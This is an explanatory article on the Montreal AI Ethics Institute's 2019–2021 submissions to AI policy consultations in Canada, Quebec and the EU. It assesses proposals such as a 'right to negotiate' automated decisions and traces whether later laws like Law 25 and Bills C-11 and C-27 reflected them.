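# The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's submissions to public consultations, 2019–2022

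## What did the institute file, and how were the filings made?

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) is a non-profit organisation that Abhishek Gupta and Renjie Butalid founded in 2018 to teach the public about the ethics of artificial intelligence. Between March 2019 and January 2021, it sent at least nine written submissions to governments, regulators and other bodies seeking comments on AI policy. The recipients included Canada's federal privacy regulator, the European Commission and a commission that advised the US government. MAIEI classes this work as advocacy. Most of its other output is educational, including a newsletter, a dictionary of AI terms and a series of reports on the state of AI ethics, which reached its eighth volume in November 2026.

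Gupta, who studied computer science at McGill University, signed eight of the nine submissions. Throughout the period he worked for Microsoft as a machine learning engineer. *Exploring the ethical implications of AI* (Akif, 2019) reported that by March 2019 he also sat on the company's AI ethics review board. The institute listed his employer beside his name on its submission to the Canadian regulator, *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (Snyder Caron and Gupta, 2020), and on its submission to the US commission (Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 2021). Officials had reason to want to know this, because Microsoft sells AI products that some of the rules under discussion would have covered. Mirka Snyder Caron, a senior associate at the institute, wrote the ninth submission, *Réponse à la Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec* (2020), alone. Gupta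 later moved to the Boston Consulting Group. He died in India on 30 September 2024, aged 31, according to *In Memoriam* (Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 2024).

In a consultation, a public body or other organisation asks for written comments before it settles a policy, a law or a set of principles. The responses are advice, and the organisation has no duty to adopt them. The Competition Bureau, which enforces Canada's competition law, says its consultations help inform its activities and keep its work relevant. In its consultation on algorithmic pricing, the Competition Bureau (2026) received more than 100 submissions and published a single report on them, so any one respondent could expect little influence.

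A response's influence is also limited by its recipient's powers. The European Commission drafts legislation. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) oversees the federal privacy law for the private sector, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), but cannot amend it. It can only advise Parliament, as the commissioner did on algorithmic pricing in the OPC's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2026). MAIEI's 2020 submission to the OPC could therefore change the law only if the OPC passed on its advice and Parliament acted on it. The benchmark for most of the privacy proposals at issue was the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and restricts decisions that software alone makes about people.

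### The nine known filings

| Date | Addressee | Authors | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 March 2019 | Australian Human Rights Commission and World Economic Forum | Gupta and Snyder Caron | White paper on a body to promote responsible innovation in AI |
| 22 March 2020 | OPC | Snyder Caron and Gupta | Twelve proposals to amend PIPEDA for AI |
| 22 March 2020 | Commission d'accès à l'information, Quebec's privacy regulator | Snyder Caron | Amendments to Quebec's private-sector privacy law |
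| June 2020 | Scottish government | Gupta | National AI strategy |
| June 2020 | European Commission | Gupta and Camylle Lanteigne | White Paper on AI |
| July 2020 | Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group | Marianna Ganapini, Lanteigne and Gupta | Revision of the Santa Clara Principles on content moderation |
| August 2020 | World Intellectual Property Organization | Allison Cohen and Gupta | Intellectual property in works and inventions made with AI |
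| September 2020 | Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition | Gupta, Lanteigne and Victoria Heath | Norms for publishing AI research |
| 13 January 2021 | US National Security Commission on AI | Gupta | Guidance on developing and fielding AI responsibly |

Where an entry gives only a month, that is when the text went online, and the addressee may have received it earlier. Two submissions went online after their listed dates. MAIEI posted the Australian one on its website on 16 April 2019, four weeks after the date on the document, and the Quebec one in April 2020.

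Seven of the nine submissions date from March to September 2020, when several public bodies were consulting on AI. The last known submission is the US filing of January 2021. Gupta kept publishing steadily in 2021 and 2022, but his papers and articles after that filing include no further response to a consultation. The closest is an October 2021 paper, published in the proceedings of an academic workshop, in which he and two co-authors criticised an AI strategy document from NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think-tank. The institute may have filed something in 2021 or 2022 under other names, and its web archive for those years is the most likely place to find any such filing.

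A 2020 report by Cohen and Gupta critiques a contact-tracing app that Mila, a Montreal AI research institute, had proposed during the pandemic. It seems to serve the same purpose as the consultation responses, but there is no sign that Mila had asked for comments, so it does not count as a filing here.

### Staff text and workshop comments

MAIEI and its method of answering consultations both grew out of a discussion group. Through 2017, Gupta hosted meetups on AI ethics in Montreal. Participants did assigned reading in advance, discussed it in small groups and then shared their conclusions with everyone. He moved the meetings online when the pandemic began, which let people outside the city join. For a consultation, the institute held a workshop on the public body's questions. Staff wrote the submission and added the workshop's comments. MAIEI published the finished text free on its website,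 and at least seven of the nine submissions also appeared on arXiv, an open repository for research papers.

The OPC filing shows the process in most detail. In February 2020 the OPC invited MAIEI to a closed roundtable of experts and asked for written comments. The institute held two workshops, on 24 and 27 February, and dated its submission 22 March. In the 78-page document, Snyder Caron and Gupta answered each of the OPC's twelve proposals with a short reply, a list of recommendations and a longer commentary. The workshop comments follow in a separate 17-page schedule, *Public Feedback from MAIEI Workshops on Privacy Legislations Amendments*.

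That separation meant a reader at the OPC could tell the staff's views from the participants'. The schedule covers eight topics, including whether the law should define AI, whether people should be able to object to an automated decision, and whether companies should have to test AI products before selling them. For each topic, it gives the question, a short answer from the group and notes on the discussion. One group wanted a licence for each AI project, with penalty points like those on a driver's licence and community service for companies that broke the rules. Another suggested a dedicated AI agency similar to the federal pesticide regulator. A third found the OPC's question about tracing data ambiguous, because it could refer either to how data is handled inside an AI system or to where the data comes from and who receives it.

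The schedule is best read as notes from separate conversations, because the answers do not form a common position and nobody seems to have tried to make them. The group on consent recommended that people be able to opt out of giving any data that a service does not need. The group on de-identification, the removal of details that identify a particular person, agreed that the law should not strictly prohibit collecting data, since the data might do some good later. A legislator could reconcile those two views, but the schedule only prints both.

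It is also hard to tell how much the workshops shaped the staff's own recommendations. The notes on automated decisions mention a "right to negotiate" such a decision with a human, and that idea became the institute's main proposal to both Canadian regulators. Participants may have coined the phrase, or they may equally have picked it up from the staff who convened the workshops. One of those staff members, Snyder Caron, edited the notes.

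The schedule lists a total of 73 registrants for the two sessions, though the number who attended may well have been lower. The authors are identified only as "Montrealers", without names, occupations or ages. The notes record no votes, so an answer attributed to "the group" could have had the support of everyone in the room or only of the few who spoke most. The participants were a small, self-selected group discussing amendments to privacy law in a metropolitan area of about four million people, so their answers are not a reliable measure of public opinion in Montreal or in Canada.

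MAIEI claims that its consultations ensure "the public's voice is included" when policymakers decide on AI. Gupta and Snyder Caron gave two reasons in the first filing of the series, the institute's *Response to the AHRC and WEF regarding Responsible Innovation in AI* (2019). They argued that open workshops produce practical solutions that cross disciplines, because participants bring first-hand experience. Their evidence for this was the institute's own experience of running such events. They also argued that people are readier to trust and accept rules they have helped to shape.

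A small group of volunteers is enough for the first argument, because good ideas can come from an unrepresentative sample. The schedule to the OPC filing contains ideas that a privacy lawyer might not have had. The second argument needs far more people. The workshops may have led up to 73 people to trust a law more, but they would not change how much the millions of others covered by the law trust it.

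The institute did not always follow this method. Quebec's regulator had also invited written comments, and MAIEI had advertised its February workshops as covering both Quebec's and Canada's privacy laws. Yet in the introduction to the Quebec filing, Snyder Caron presented the answers as the institute's own and did not mention the workshops. The filing has the same date as the OPC filing, opens with French versions of the same three general statements, and refers readers to the OPC filing for the right to negotiate. It looks like a companion piece by the same author, written to the same deadline.

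Later submissions again drew on workshops. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute said, in nearly the same words, that its filings on the Santa Clara Principles and on intellectual property rested on the insights of its staff, "supplemented by workshop contributions from the AI Ethics community". The workshop on intellectual property took place on 5 July 2020. The institute held one for the US commission on 23 September 2020 and filed almost four months later. The phrase "the AI Ethics community", which replaced "Montrealers", fits the move online and also describes a narrower public, defined by an interest in the subject. The number of registrants is known only for the OPC workshops.

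All nine filings represent the views of a few named authors, one of whom signed nearly all of them. Workshop participants contributed, but nobody can now measure how much they influenced the text.

### Acknowledgement and match

Two kinds of evidence bear on whether the filings changed any policy. An *acknowledgement* is a passage in the recipient's document that names or cites the filing. A *match* is a later law or policy that agrees with what the filing recommended, though no evidence shows that the filing caused it.

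An acknowledgement proves that a filing reached someone who thought it worth recording, but not that it changed anyone's mind, unless the recipient also explains what it took from the text. Academic citations are easy to get because copies of the filings are on arXiv, and they can't substitute for evidence from the recipient.

Matches between MAIEI's advice and later laws are easy to find but are weak evidence of influence. Many respondents to a consultation recommend the same things, often because they all draw on the GDPR. The body running the consultation may also have had the idea first. For example, Quebec's regulator proposed a ban, with exceptions, on using sensitive information such as ethnic origin or health to build profiles of people, and Snyder Caron replied only "Oui". If Quebec had then enacted the ban, the law would have matched MAIEI's advice even though the idea came from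 the regulator.

According to Gupta's profile on The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public, the consultation group he built made "significant contributions" to the PIPEDA amendments, Scotland's AI strategy and the European Commission's guidelines on trustworthy AI, among others. A submission is a kind of contribution, but an author's profile is not enough to establish that it was significant, because that depends on what the recipient did with it.

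The test can also miss real influence. The OPC's roundtable was closed, and an official may have used a point from it without recording the source. Without an acknowledgement, it is unknown whether the institute had any influence, so there is no basis for claiming that it did.

The institute still gives lawmakers this kind of advice. On 16 November 2026, Butalid urged the House of Commons ethics committee to back a general ban on "surveillance pricing", in which businesses use personal information to set a price for each customer (Karadeglija, 2026, *Surveillance pricing could lead to more expensive groceries for some, MPs hear*).

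## What did it tell Canadian privacy regulators, and did the law follow?

In January 2020 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) asked experts to comment on eleven ideas for amending PIPEDA in its *Consultation on the OPC's Proposals for ensuring appropriate regulation of artificial intelligence* (2020), although the institute's filing gives the number as twelve. PIPEDA relies mainly on consent. A company tells people why it wants their information, asks for their agreement, and collects only what that purpose requires. The OPC thought AI made all of these rules harder to apply, because developers want as much data as they can get and often learn how they can use it only after analysing it. Its proposals included a legal definition of AI, a right to object to automated decisions, alternatives to consent, and powers for the OPC to issue binding orders and fines, which it lacked.

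Snyder Caron and Gupta agreed with most of this. The cover of their filing is dated 2 March, before the OPC's deadline of 13 March, and the institute's web page is dated 22 March.

### Rules for AI without a definition of AI

The OPC first asked whether AI should have its own rules or follow the same ones as any other use of personal data. The institute wanted Parliament to keep PIPEDA technology-neutral, meaning that it applies whatever tools a company uses, and the government to add specific duties for AI in regulations or a binding code of practice. Regulations are quicker to amend than a statute. They also specify what an "appropriate" safeguard is, which companies have to guess under a neutral law.

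Snyder Caron and Gupta advised against defining AI, because some harmful systems would fall outside any definition. They preferred to regulate "socio-technical systems", meaning software, databases and other tools working together, along with the people involved. They argued that an algorithm without data is harmless, and that the risk begins when someone connects it to a database or a camera. That is a sensible account of where the harm comes from, but it doesn't solve the problem of definition, because a spreadsheet and the clerk who updates it could count as a socio-technical system. The code of practice would have to specify which systems matter, and companies could then argue about its limits.

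The filing also supported a legal duty of privacy by design, which means building protections into a product from the start, and asked for a matching duty on human rights. Before selling an AI product, companies would have to check its design for unlawful bias and security flaws, check again once they had a prototype, and then test the prototype on employees and customers who volunteer. Snyder Caron and Gupta wanted the same tests for products that rely on another company's AI, such as a face recognition service developed abroad. They did not want a flat ban on bias. For example, a medical system could perform worse if it ignored the fact that heart attacks are more common in men than in women.

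The institute was stricter on consent than the regulator. The OPC had raised the possibility of other legal grounds for using data, such as the GDPR's "legitimate interests", which let a company use data without permission if people's rights do not outweigh those interests. Snyder Caron and Gupta replied that the public found the phrase vague and that PIPEDA's existing list of exceptions was clearer. They proposed strengthening consent with plain language, videos and even a test of whether the user had understood. But they conceded that nobody had shown an efficient way to make consent meaningful, even for simple products. A comprehension test for every new service would add to the burden that already leads people to click "agree" without reading.

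On enforcement, the institute supported fines and inspections that need no prior complaint, but suggested that a first inspection end with recommendations and a reasonable period to carry them out. A company would face a formal investigation only if it failed to do so in time. The institute preferred fines set as a share of turnover, because a fixed sum can be smaller than the profit from breaking the law. It also suggested shifting the burden of proof to the company, since a customer has neither the money nor the expertise to prove what went wrong inside the company's software. It warned that a certificate may cover only part of a system while customers assume it covers the whole.

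### The right to negotiate

The OPC had proposed two rights modelled on the GDPR: a right to object to automated decisions, and a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Snyder Caron and Gupta thought the second would be easy to evade. "There is nothing like sole automation", they wrote, because a company can always have an employee, a "token human", approve whatever the software recommends. Even an employee who checks each case carefully at first may come to defer to the software, so that the decision is effectively automated.

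The institute also doubted that people could use a right to object. To contest a decision, a person needs some idea of whether a fairer one was possible, which is hard to judge because complex models are hard to explain. Correcting a mistake in the data may not help either, because data used to train a model has already shaped it and is difficult to remove.

They also complained that objecting only lets a person oppose a decision. Someone refused a loan usually wants the loan, and a decision can be unwelcome without being illegal. They therefore proposed a "right to negotiate with a human", which the institute reused that June in its response to the European Commission. The company would give the reasons for its decision, and the person could dispute them or present new information to someone with the power to change the result, though the company could still refuse.

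Suppose a woman applies for a $20,000 loan on a bank's website. Before she enters anything, the bank tells her that software will make the decision, how the system works and what will happen to her data. She consents and provides only the information the software needs. The software rejects her application. The bank gives her the reasons, a missed credit card payment and only four months in her job, and tells her how to reach an employee and what further information might help. She shows the employee that the card company recorded the missed payment by mistake, and that her new job is a promotion in a field where she has worked for nine years.

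The employee must understand the software's findings and have the authority to depart from them. The filing then sets a three-part test:

1. Can the employee verify and guarantee that the decision does not rest on illegal discrimination or a breach of privacy or other rights?
2. What factors determined the result, and do they appear reasonable, both objectively and subjectively?
3. Where possible, what could the customer do or provide to change the result and obtain a contract?

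The answer to the second question has changed here because one factor was wrong and the other was misleading. For the third question, the employee might ask for a letter from her employer. If the bank still refuses, the software can offer to consult her other accounts or databases. That requires a new explanation and new consent, which covers only this decision.

The most useful part of the proposal is the requirement that the employee be able to change the result, because a right to speak to a human does little for a customer if that person can only repeat the refusal. The customer can also have the decision reviewed even when nobody can fully explain the model, although she will struggle to dispute factors that the bank can't identify.

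The first problem with the test is the guarantee. Discrimination by software rarely shows up in a single file. If the model gives lower scores to applicants from certain postal codes, and most people there belong to one ethnic group, the pattern appears only when someone compares many applications. An auditor could do that, but a loan officer with one customer on the phone could not honestly give the guarantee.

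The second question conflicts with the filing's own commentary. Snyder Caron and Gupta rejected the "right to reasonable inferences" proposed by the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt. They thought reasonableness was too subjective a standard, and that businesses should be free to draw any lawful inference, "reasonable or not". They gave the example of a bank that adds social media behaviour to its credit scores because research suggests this makes them more accurate. They said the bank should be free to do so even if some of its inferences look wrong to the customer, though it might need her consent to use the data.

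That concession can be defended, because lenders have always relied on rough generalisations, and a law requiring every one of them to be reasonable would have regulators second-guessing ordinary business judgement. But if the woman's score fell because of what her friends post online, she can argue under the test that this factor is unreasonable, while the commentary lets the bank keep using it. Snyder Caron and Gupta did not settle which should prevail. On the most natural reading, she can make her argument but gains no remedy. If the bank hears her out and still refuses, she must rely on existing discrimination or consumer law.

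Negotiation can also be unfair. The filing acknowledges that human decisions can be prejudiced, but it includes no check on which customers get exceptions. Customers who argue well or remind the loan officer of a friend may do better than others with the same finances.

### The Quebec proposals

Quebec's regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, had asked whether the GDPR's definition of profiling was adequate. Snyder Caron thought the definition depended too much on whether a company could identify the person, and proposed that any description of an individual or group by human attributes count as a profile. The law would recognise four levels of activity (profiling, analysis, prediction and decision), with stronger safeguards at each. A bank would be profiling when it compiled a borrower's history, analysing when it studied that history, predicting when it estimated the risk of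 default, and deciding when it refused the loan. The duties would begin as soon as a company intended to do any of these things, before it had built a prototype.

Snyder Caron also proposed several rebuttable presumptions, which are facts that a court accepts unless the other side disproves them. One was that a piece of information can identify a person, because details that identify nobody on their own can do so in combination (the "mosaic effect"). This puts the burden of proof on the party that knows what the data contains. Another presumption would treat any act or decision not made at random as a prediction. That goes much too far, because it covers nearly everything a business does on purpose.

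The regulator had suggested that companies switch off profiling by default, so that people could choose whether to turn it on. Snyder Caron objected that this wording assumed the profiling was already running, and argued that companies should instead have a duty not to activate it ("ne pas activer") until the person had given free and informed consent and safeguards were in place. The change makes little difference to customers, since profiling is off by default either way. It matters more to a company that has yet to build its system, because it requires consent and safeguards before profiling begins.

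In the filing, the institute acknowledged that most people might refuse profiling if refusing were easy, and asked legislators to consider the effect on social media companies that depend on advertising. It also said that nobody should have worse access to credit for staying off social media. That is hard to reconcile with the OPC filing, in which a bank could score its customers on their social media activity.

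### What the OPC recommended

The OPC received 86 submissions. In November 2020 it published its conclusions, *A Regulatory Framework for AI* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2020), with a report it had commissioned from Ignacio Cofone, then a law professor at McGill University. McGill dates the report's release to 12 November (*Ignacio Cofone authors policy report for the Office of the Privacy Commissioner*, McGill University, 2020).

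| Subject | OPC, January 2020 | MAIEI, March 2020 | OPC, November 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of AI | Put forward for comment | Against; neutral law plus binding rules for AI | Neutral law that defines automated decision-making instead |
| "Solely" automated decisions | A right not to be subject to them | No decision is solely automated | Drop "solely" |
| Individual's remedy | Right to object | Right to negotiate | Right to contest |
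| Grounds other than consent | Yes, where consent is impracticable | Keep PIPEDA's existing exceptions | New exceptions, including legitimate commercial interests |
| Compulsory testing before sale | Asked whether it was feasible or desirable | Yes | Not among the recommendations |
| Orders, fines and inspections | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The OPC came closest to the institute's position on the word "solely". It warned that a company could add a human role merely to evade its obligations, which is the token human argument, though the OPC didn't use that name. In *Policy Proposals for PIPEDA Reform to Address Artificial Intelligence Report*, Cofone (2020) wrote that "there is no such thing as a purely automated decision", which is almost what the institute had said. But Cofone also called the GDPR's exception for decisions with a human in the loop "heavily criticized" and reported that the consultation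 feedback had raised it as a concern, so the objection was familiar and MAIEI was one of several possible sources for it.

The right to contest resembles the right to negotiate, and the OPC defended it in a similar way. It reasoned that objecting is all or nothing, whereas a person who contests a decision can keep using the service. But the OPC named Article 22 of the GDPR as its model, which it had already described in its January paper. That article lets people put their view to a human and challenge the result. The OPC's version also offers less than the institute's. Cofone wanted a human to take a second look for systemic problems in the software, and neither document requires the company to tell the customer what would change the outcome.

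Neither document names MAIEI in its main text. One of the 269 footnotes in Cofone's report supports a sentence about how respondents disliked the human-in-the-loop exception. If that footnote refers to the institute, it would count as an acknowledgement.

Many of the other respondents wanted the same things. Cofone found that most of the feedback was against defining AI, 74% was in favour of binding orders and fines, and 67% was in favour of a duty to keep records of where data comes from and how it is used. Kak and Richardson (2020), of the AI Now Institute at New York University, also responded to each of the OPC's proposals in order.

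### Two federal bills that lapsed

The government introduced Bill C-11, which would have replaced PIPEDA's privacy rules, on 17 November 2020. That was five days after the OPC released its advice, too soon for the advice to have shaped the draft. The bill would have let people ask for an explanation of an automated decision. It covered any system that "assists or replaces" human judgement, so a company could not have avoided it by adding a token human. This too matches the institute's advice, but the government already had the wording from the Treasury Board's 2019 directive on automated decisions in federal departments. Bill C-11 died when Parliament was dissolved for the 2021 election.

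Its successor, Bill C-27, followed in June 2022. The Library of Parliament's summary of the bill listed the OPC's 2020 proposals on AI among the calls for reform that the bill responded to, but this doesn't show that the institute's advice reached the bill through those proposals. The bill contained three proposed laws: one on consumer privacy, one creating a tribunal and one on AI (Centre for Digital Rights, *Summary of Report on Bill C-27*, 2023). The privacy law kept the right to an explanation but limited it to decisions that could significantly affect a person. It also allowed companies to use some data without consent for their legitimate interests, and the AI law defined an AI system. Snyder Caron and Gupta had advised against both provisions.

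Neither bill included a right to contest or negotiate an automated decision. C-27 died when the government prorogued Parliament in January 2025, leaving PIPEDA without the changes that the OPC and the institute had sought five years earlier. The separate law for federal institutions has drawn similar criticism from Cofone (2026), who called its inadequacy for AI "evident" in *Privacy Act Reform for the Age of AI*. In 2020, Snyder Caron and Gupta had asked for stricter rules for public bodies than for companies, because public bodies hold so much sensitive data.

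### Quebec's Law 25

Quebec's government introduced Bill 64 in June 2020, less than three months after the institute's filing, and the legislature passed it in September 2021 as Law 25. Two of the sections it added to the province's private-sector privacy act, 8.1 and 12.1, directly concern Snyder Caron's recommendations. Both took effect in September 2023.

Section 8.1 covers technology that can identify, locate or profile a person. As introduced, it required companies to tell people about any means available to *deactivate* those functions. The version that passed requires companies to tell people how to *activate* them. This turned an opt-out into an opt-in, because the functions must be off by default for people to activate them. The new wording happens to use the verb Snyder Caron had preferred.

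The regulator is a likelier source for the change, because it had published its own proposal to have profiling off by default before the institute replied. The Commission d'accès à l'information's *Intelligence artificielle et protection des renseignements personnels* (2021) explains that the regulator used its consultation results to prepare its brief to the legislature on Bill 64. The brief recommended privacy by default as a way to govern profiling, in line with the regulator's original proposal. The responses could still have reached legislators through the regulator, which may also have heard the institute in person, since it joined the OPC's consultation day on 28 February 2020.

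Particular respondents are also hard to trace in the summary by the Commission d'accès à l'information, because its account of the main themes attributes comments to "certains" or "plusieurs" (some or several) respondents without naming them. One respondent praised the Commission for leaving AI undefined, which fits Snyder Caron's views and probably those of others. Some suggested heavier duties for riskier uses of data, an idea close to the four-level scheme, and cited the GDPR as the model. The Commission replied that Bill 64 already varied its obligations to some extent. Law 25 defines profiling much as the GDPR does, and neither section contains the four levels or the presumptions.

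Section 12.1 comes closer to a right to negotiate than anything in the federal bills. If a bank's software refuses a loan, the bank must tell the customer that the decision was automated. On request, it must also disclose the information it used and the main reasons for the result, and tell her that she can have errors corrected. She can then make her case to an employee who is "in a position to review the decision", which should rule out a reviewer with no real power. But the section applies only to decisions based "exclusively" on automated processing. If a clerk approves the software's refusal before it goes out, the bank can argue that a human took part and the section doesn't apply.

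## What did it tell the European Commission, and what did the EU do?

On 19 February 2020 the European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* and asked the public to comment by 14 June. In the first half, on "excellence", the Commission proposed to invest more in research, coordinate member states' policies and help small firms and public services adopt AI. In the second half, on "trust", it set out options for a law.

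The Commission planned to put new duties only on high-risk AI. An application would count as high-risk if it belonged to a sector where serious harm was likely, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and the particular use was also dangerous. Software that schedules hospital appointments would not count, because that use is not dangerous. A few uses would count in any sector, including recruitment and remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. High-risk systems would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information, accuracy and human oversight. Companies could apply for a voluntary label for their other AI systems.

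The institute replied with a 20-page paper, *European Commission's Whitepaper on AI 2020* (2020). Gupta and Camylle Lanteigne, a researcher at the institute, answered the Commission's 15 questions, mostly by scoring options from 1 to 5 or ticking a box, and explained their choices. They also made 15 recommendations, which they repeated in a web summary, *Response to the European Commission's white paper on AI (2020)* (Gupta and Lanteigne, 2020). They seem to have finished in a hurry. Several footnotes give 14 June, the closing date, as the access date for web pages, and the passage on record-keeping stops mid-sentence.

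### Research money and public services

Seven of the recommendations are about excellence, and most of them favour spreading money and talent widely. Gupta and Lanteigne gave a network of research centres a 5 and a single flagship centre a 3, citing Canada's AI institutes in Montreal, Toronto and Alberta. They gave start-up funding and training a 5 each because they feared a few cities would otherwise draw skilled young people away from everywhere else. For small firms, they thought help with expertise (5) mattered much more than publicity about the benefits of AI (2). They also wanted Europe to pool data through techniques such as federated learning, which trains a shared model without gathering the data in one place. Finally, they wanted Europe to align its policies with those of its main trading partners, and cited their Scottish filing on this point.

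They were less enthusiastic about AI in government, giving only a 2 to promoting its adoption by the public sector. They saw no value in adoption for its own sake and thought that ordinary cybersecurity left machine learning systems exposed to new kinds of attack. In the next question, though, they gave a 4 to promoting adoption "by business and the public sector". They did not explain the higher score, but it may be because this item also covers companies.

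The institute's rating of 2 for European testing facilities is harder to defend. It reasoned that nobody yet had a standard way to compare the trustworthiness of AI systems, but a well-funded testing centre might help develop one. The institute also went on to ask for compulsory requirements on every AI system, and somebody would have to test whether systems met them.

### Scoring the requirements

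The Commission hired consultants to analyse the replies. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) went through 408 position papers and counted how often respondents raised five of the six requirements the institute had scored.

| Requirement | MAIEI's score | Mentions in 408 position papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
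| Keeping records and data | 5 | 94 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 5 | 66 |
| Clear liability and safety rules | 5 | Not in this count |
| Quality of training data | 4 | 97 |
| Human oversight | 3 | 109 |
| Information on a system's purpose and nature | 2 | 78 |

Respondents brought up human oversight more than any other requirement, but the institute scored it second lowest. Gupta and Lanteigne did not oppose oversight, but they thought it worthless if the person in charge was a "token human", as the institute had argued in Canada. They recommended appointing only people who understand the system and can explain its risks to others. The institute ranked record-keeping first because it makes other checks possible. Good logs let an investigator work out afterwards what a system did, much as security analysts do after a break-in.

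The 2 for information is puzzling, and they gave no reason for it. In an earlier answer, they gave a 5 to the concern that AI may act in ways nobody can explain. They may have meant that a general description of a system is of little use to someone who wants to know why it rejected her. That is true, but she has to know a system was used before she can ask about it.

### The same rules for every system

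The institute disagreed most sharply with the Commission over the high-risk test. Gupta and Lanteigne wanted medium-risk and low-risk systems to meet "similar compulsory requirements". Their main example was seemingly harmless software that labels the photographs on a phone. Google's version once labelled a picture of a Black man and woman as "gorillas". They argued that an error like this feeds racist stereotypes and can damage people's mental health, even if nobody loses a job or goes to prison. They also argued that companies can combine harmless-looking modules into a larger system with unforeseen effects, and can reuse data, for example by training a face recognition system on photographs that people uploaded for sorting.

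The example shows that the White Paper's categories would miss some real harms, but not that every requirement should apply to every system. Better training data and more testing might have prevented the Google error, but assigning a human overseer to each person's photo album would be absurd. The institute never said which requirements a low-risk product could do without, or what its proposal would cost.

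Renda and colleagues planned cost estimates for a law covering all new AI systems and for one covering only high-risk systems. They estimated that the training-data requirement would cost €2,763 for an AI system worth €170,000, or about 1.6% of its value. That is only one of five requirements, but the estimate suggests that the institute's position was not far-fetched.

There was also a good case for starting small. In *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*, Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020), a group of academics led from Cambridge, supported limiting the first rules to high-risk uses, where people's lives or liberty are at stake. The EU could make sure the system worked and then consider extending it. They shared some of the institute's worries, and noted that a social media recommendation system may be low-risk with thousands of users but a danger to society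 with tens of millions. They proposed adding more tiers of risk later.

Elsewhere in the paper, Gupta and Lanteigne asked for a "graduated approach" to explanation, in which the required degree of transparency would vary. They noted that regulated sectors such as finance and healthcare can use simple models that people can follow, like decision trees, while neural networks are much more opaque. This approach is compatible with equal standards if every company must explain its system and only the amount of detail varies. But lawmakers would then have to decide which companies must give more detail, and the obvious criterion is how much harm a system could do, which would bring back a version of the risk tiers the institute had rejected.

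### A ban on facial recognition, or a pause?

Recommendation 11 is to ban facial recognition technology. The institute argued briefly that a ban would reduce discrimination and breaches of fundamental rights. IBM had just announced that it would stop developing the technology over concerns about racial profiling, and the institute took this as evidence that a ban was not premature. One company's withdrawal is weak support for a ban across a whole continent. The recommendation has no exceptions, so read literally it would also ban using facial recognition to unlock your own phone.

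The Commission then asked about biometric identification in public places, such as face recognition. Gupta and Lanteigne ticked the box saying that nobody should use such systems there until the EU had specific rules in place, rather than the one saying that they should never be allowed. They based this on their workshops, where people had mostly discussed contact-tracing apps and doubted that governments and technology companies would delete the data after the pandemic. One participant proposed asking for a good reason *not* to regulate facial recognition, and Gupta and Lanteigne agreed. They added that any biometric system in use should work and be by far the best way of doing its job.

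These answers don't fit together well. The question covered face recognition as well as other methods, such as identifying people by their walk, and a ban was one of the options. Support for a ban on face recognition and a pause on the other methods therefore doesn't easily explain the difference. The likeliest explanation is that the body of the paper describes a ban as something the EU "could" do, and the list of recommendations at the front rewords this as an instruction.

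The institute made a similar mistake when the Commission asked whether existing law was enough. It ticked the box for a law that "may have some gaps" and not the one for new legislation, but wrote underneath that the EU should introduce new rules. Anyone counting only the boxes would have placed the institute among the more cautious respondents.

### Negotiation, a label and liability

The institute reused the right to negotiate, which it had proposed in its Canadian filing, as a remedy for inaccurate AI. Gupta and Lanteigne scored accuracy 4 and every other concern 5. They argued that accuracy was less of a problem than what happens after an error, because people trust a mathematical system too readily and may have no way to appeal. They added nothing to the proposal to suit EU law, where the GDPR already gave people some right to contest automated decisions.

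On the voluntary label, the institute chose the second most favourable answer and added the condition that it "must be backed by economic incentives". Its model was SECure, a certificate for environmentally and socially responsible AI that the response's two writers had proposed with a third author that same month. Consumers would look for certified products, and companies would improve their systems to win those customers. The institute said openly that it was recommending its own scheme.

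The incentive works only if the customer chooses the AI. Someone buying a phone might compare labels, but a loan applicant does not choose the bank's scoring software. The institute had also warned in its Canadian filing that customers may read too much into a certificate. If all systems had to meet similar compulsory rules, a label would add less, though it could still cover carbon emissions, which were not among the Commission's requirements. The two recommendations are compatible because the institute preferred compulsory rules and treated the label as a second choice.

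The institute also wanted to revise liability law for all AI applications. A bank is liable if its employee discriminates against an applicant, but if software does it, the applicant may not know whether to blame the bank, the developer, both or neither. The institute suggested looking for a way to let companies avoid liability for unintended harm by showing that they had taken every necessary measure, but warned that this must not become an easy way to escape responsibility.

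### How other respondents answered

The Commission received more than 1,250 contributions, according to a notice in the law journal *eucrim* (Wahl 2020). Of those who answered the questionnaire, 42.5% wanted to limit new requirements to high-risk applications, while 30.6% had doubts about such a limit, a view the institute shared. Science|Business reported that support for the limit was higher in industry, at 54.6%. The institute agreed with the larger group on liability, where 60.7% wanted to revise the EU's Product Liability Directive to cover certain AI risks and 47% wanted to adapt national rules for all AI applications.

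Like the Montreal institute, the Open Society European Policy Institute (2021), part of the Open Society Foundations, argued against regulating only high-risk uses. The Scottish Government's *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence* similarly describes the requirements as relevant to all AI applications.

Opinions on biometrics varied more. Renda and colleagues found at least 19 position papers in favour of banning remote biometric identification in public spaces, at least seven in favour of a moratorium, and at least 19 that would allow it under strict safeguards. The institute's paper could fit either of the first two groups. Belfield and colleagues ticked the same box as the institute and explicitly called their position a moratorium. At least 21 papers were sceptical of labelling, and at least eight clearly favoured it. The sceptics thought a label would burden small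 firms, confuse consumers or not work.

None of this amounts to an acknowledgement of the institute. In their chapter on the consultation, Renda and colleagues quoted OpenAI and the US Chamber of Commerce by name, but not MAIEI, and their bibliography has no entry under the institute's name. They also gave the Commission a spreadsheet with a short summary of each position paper, and the Commission posted the full feedback for download. The institute's paper may well appear in both, along with every other respondent's.

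### The AI Act in December 2026

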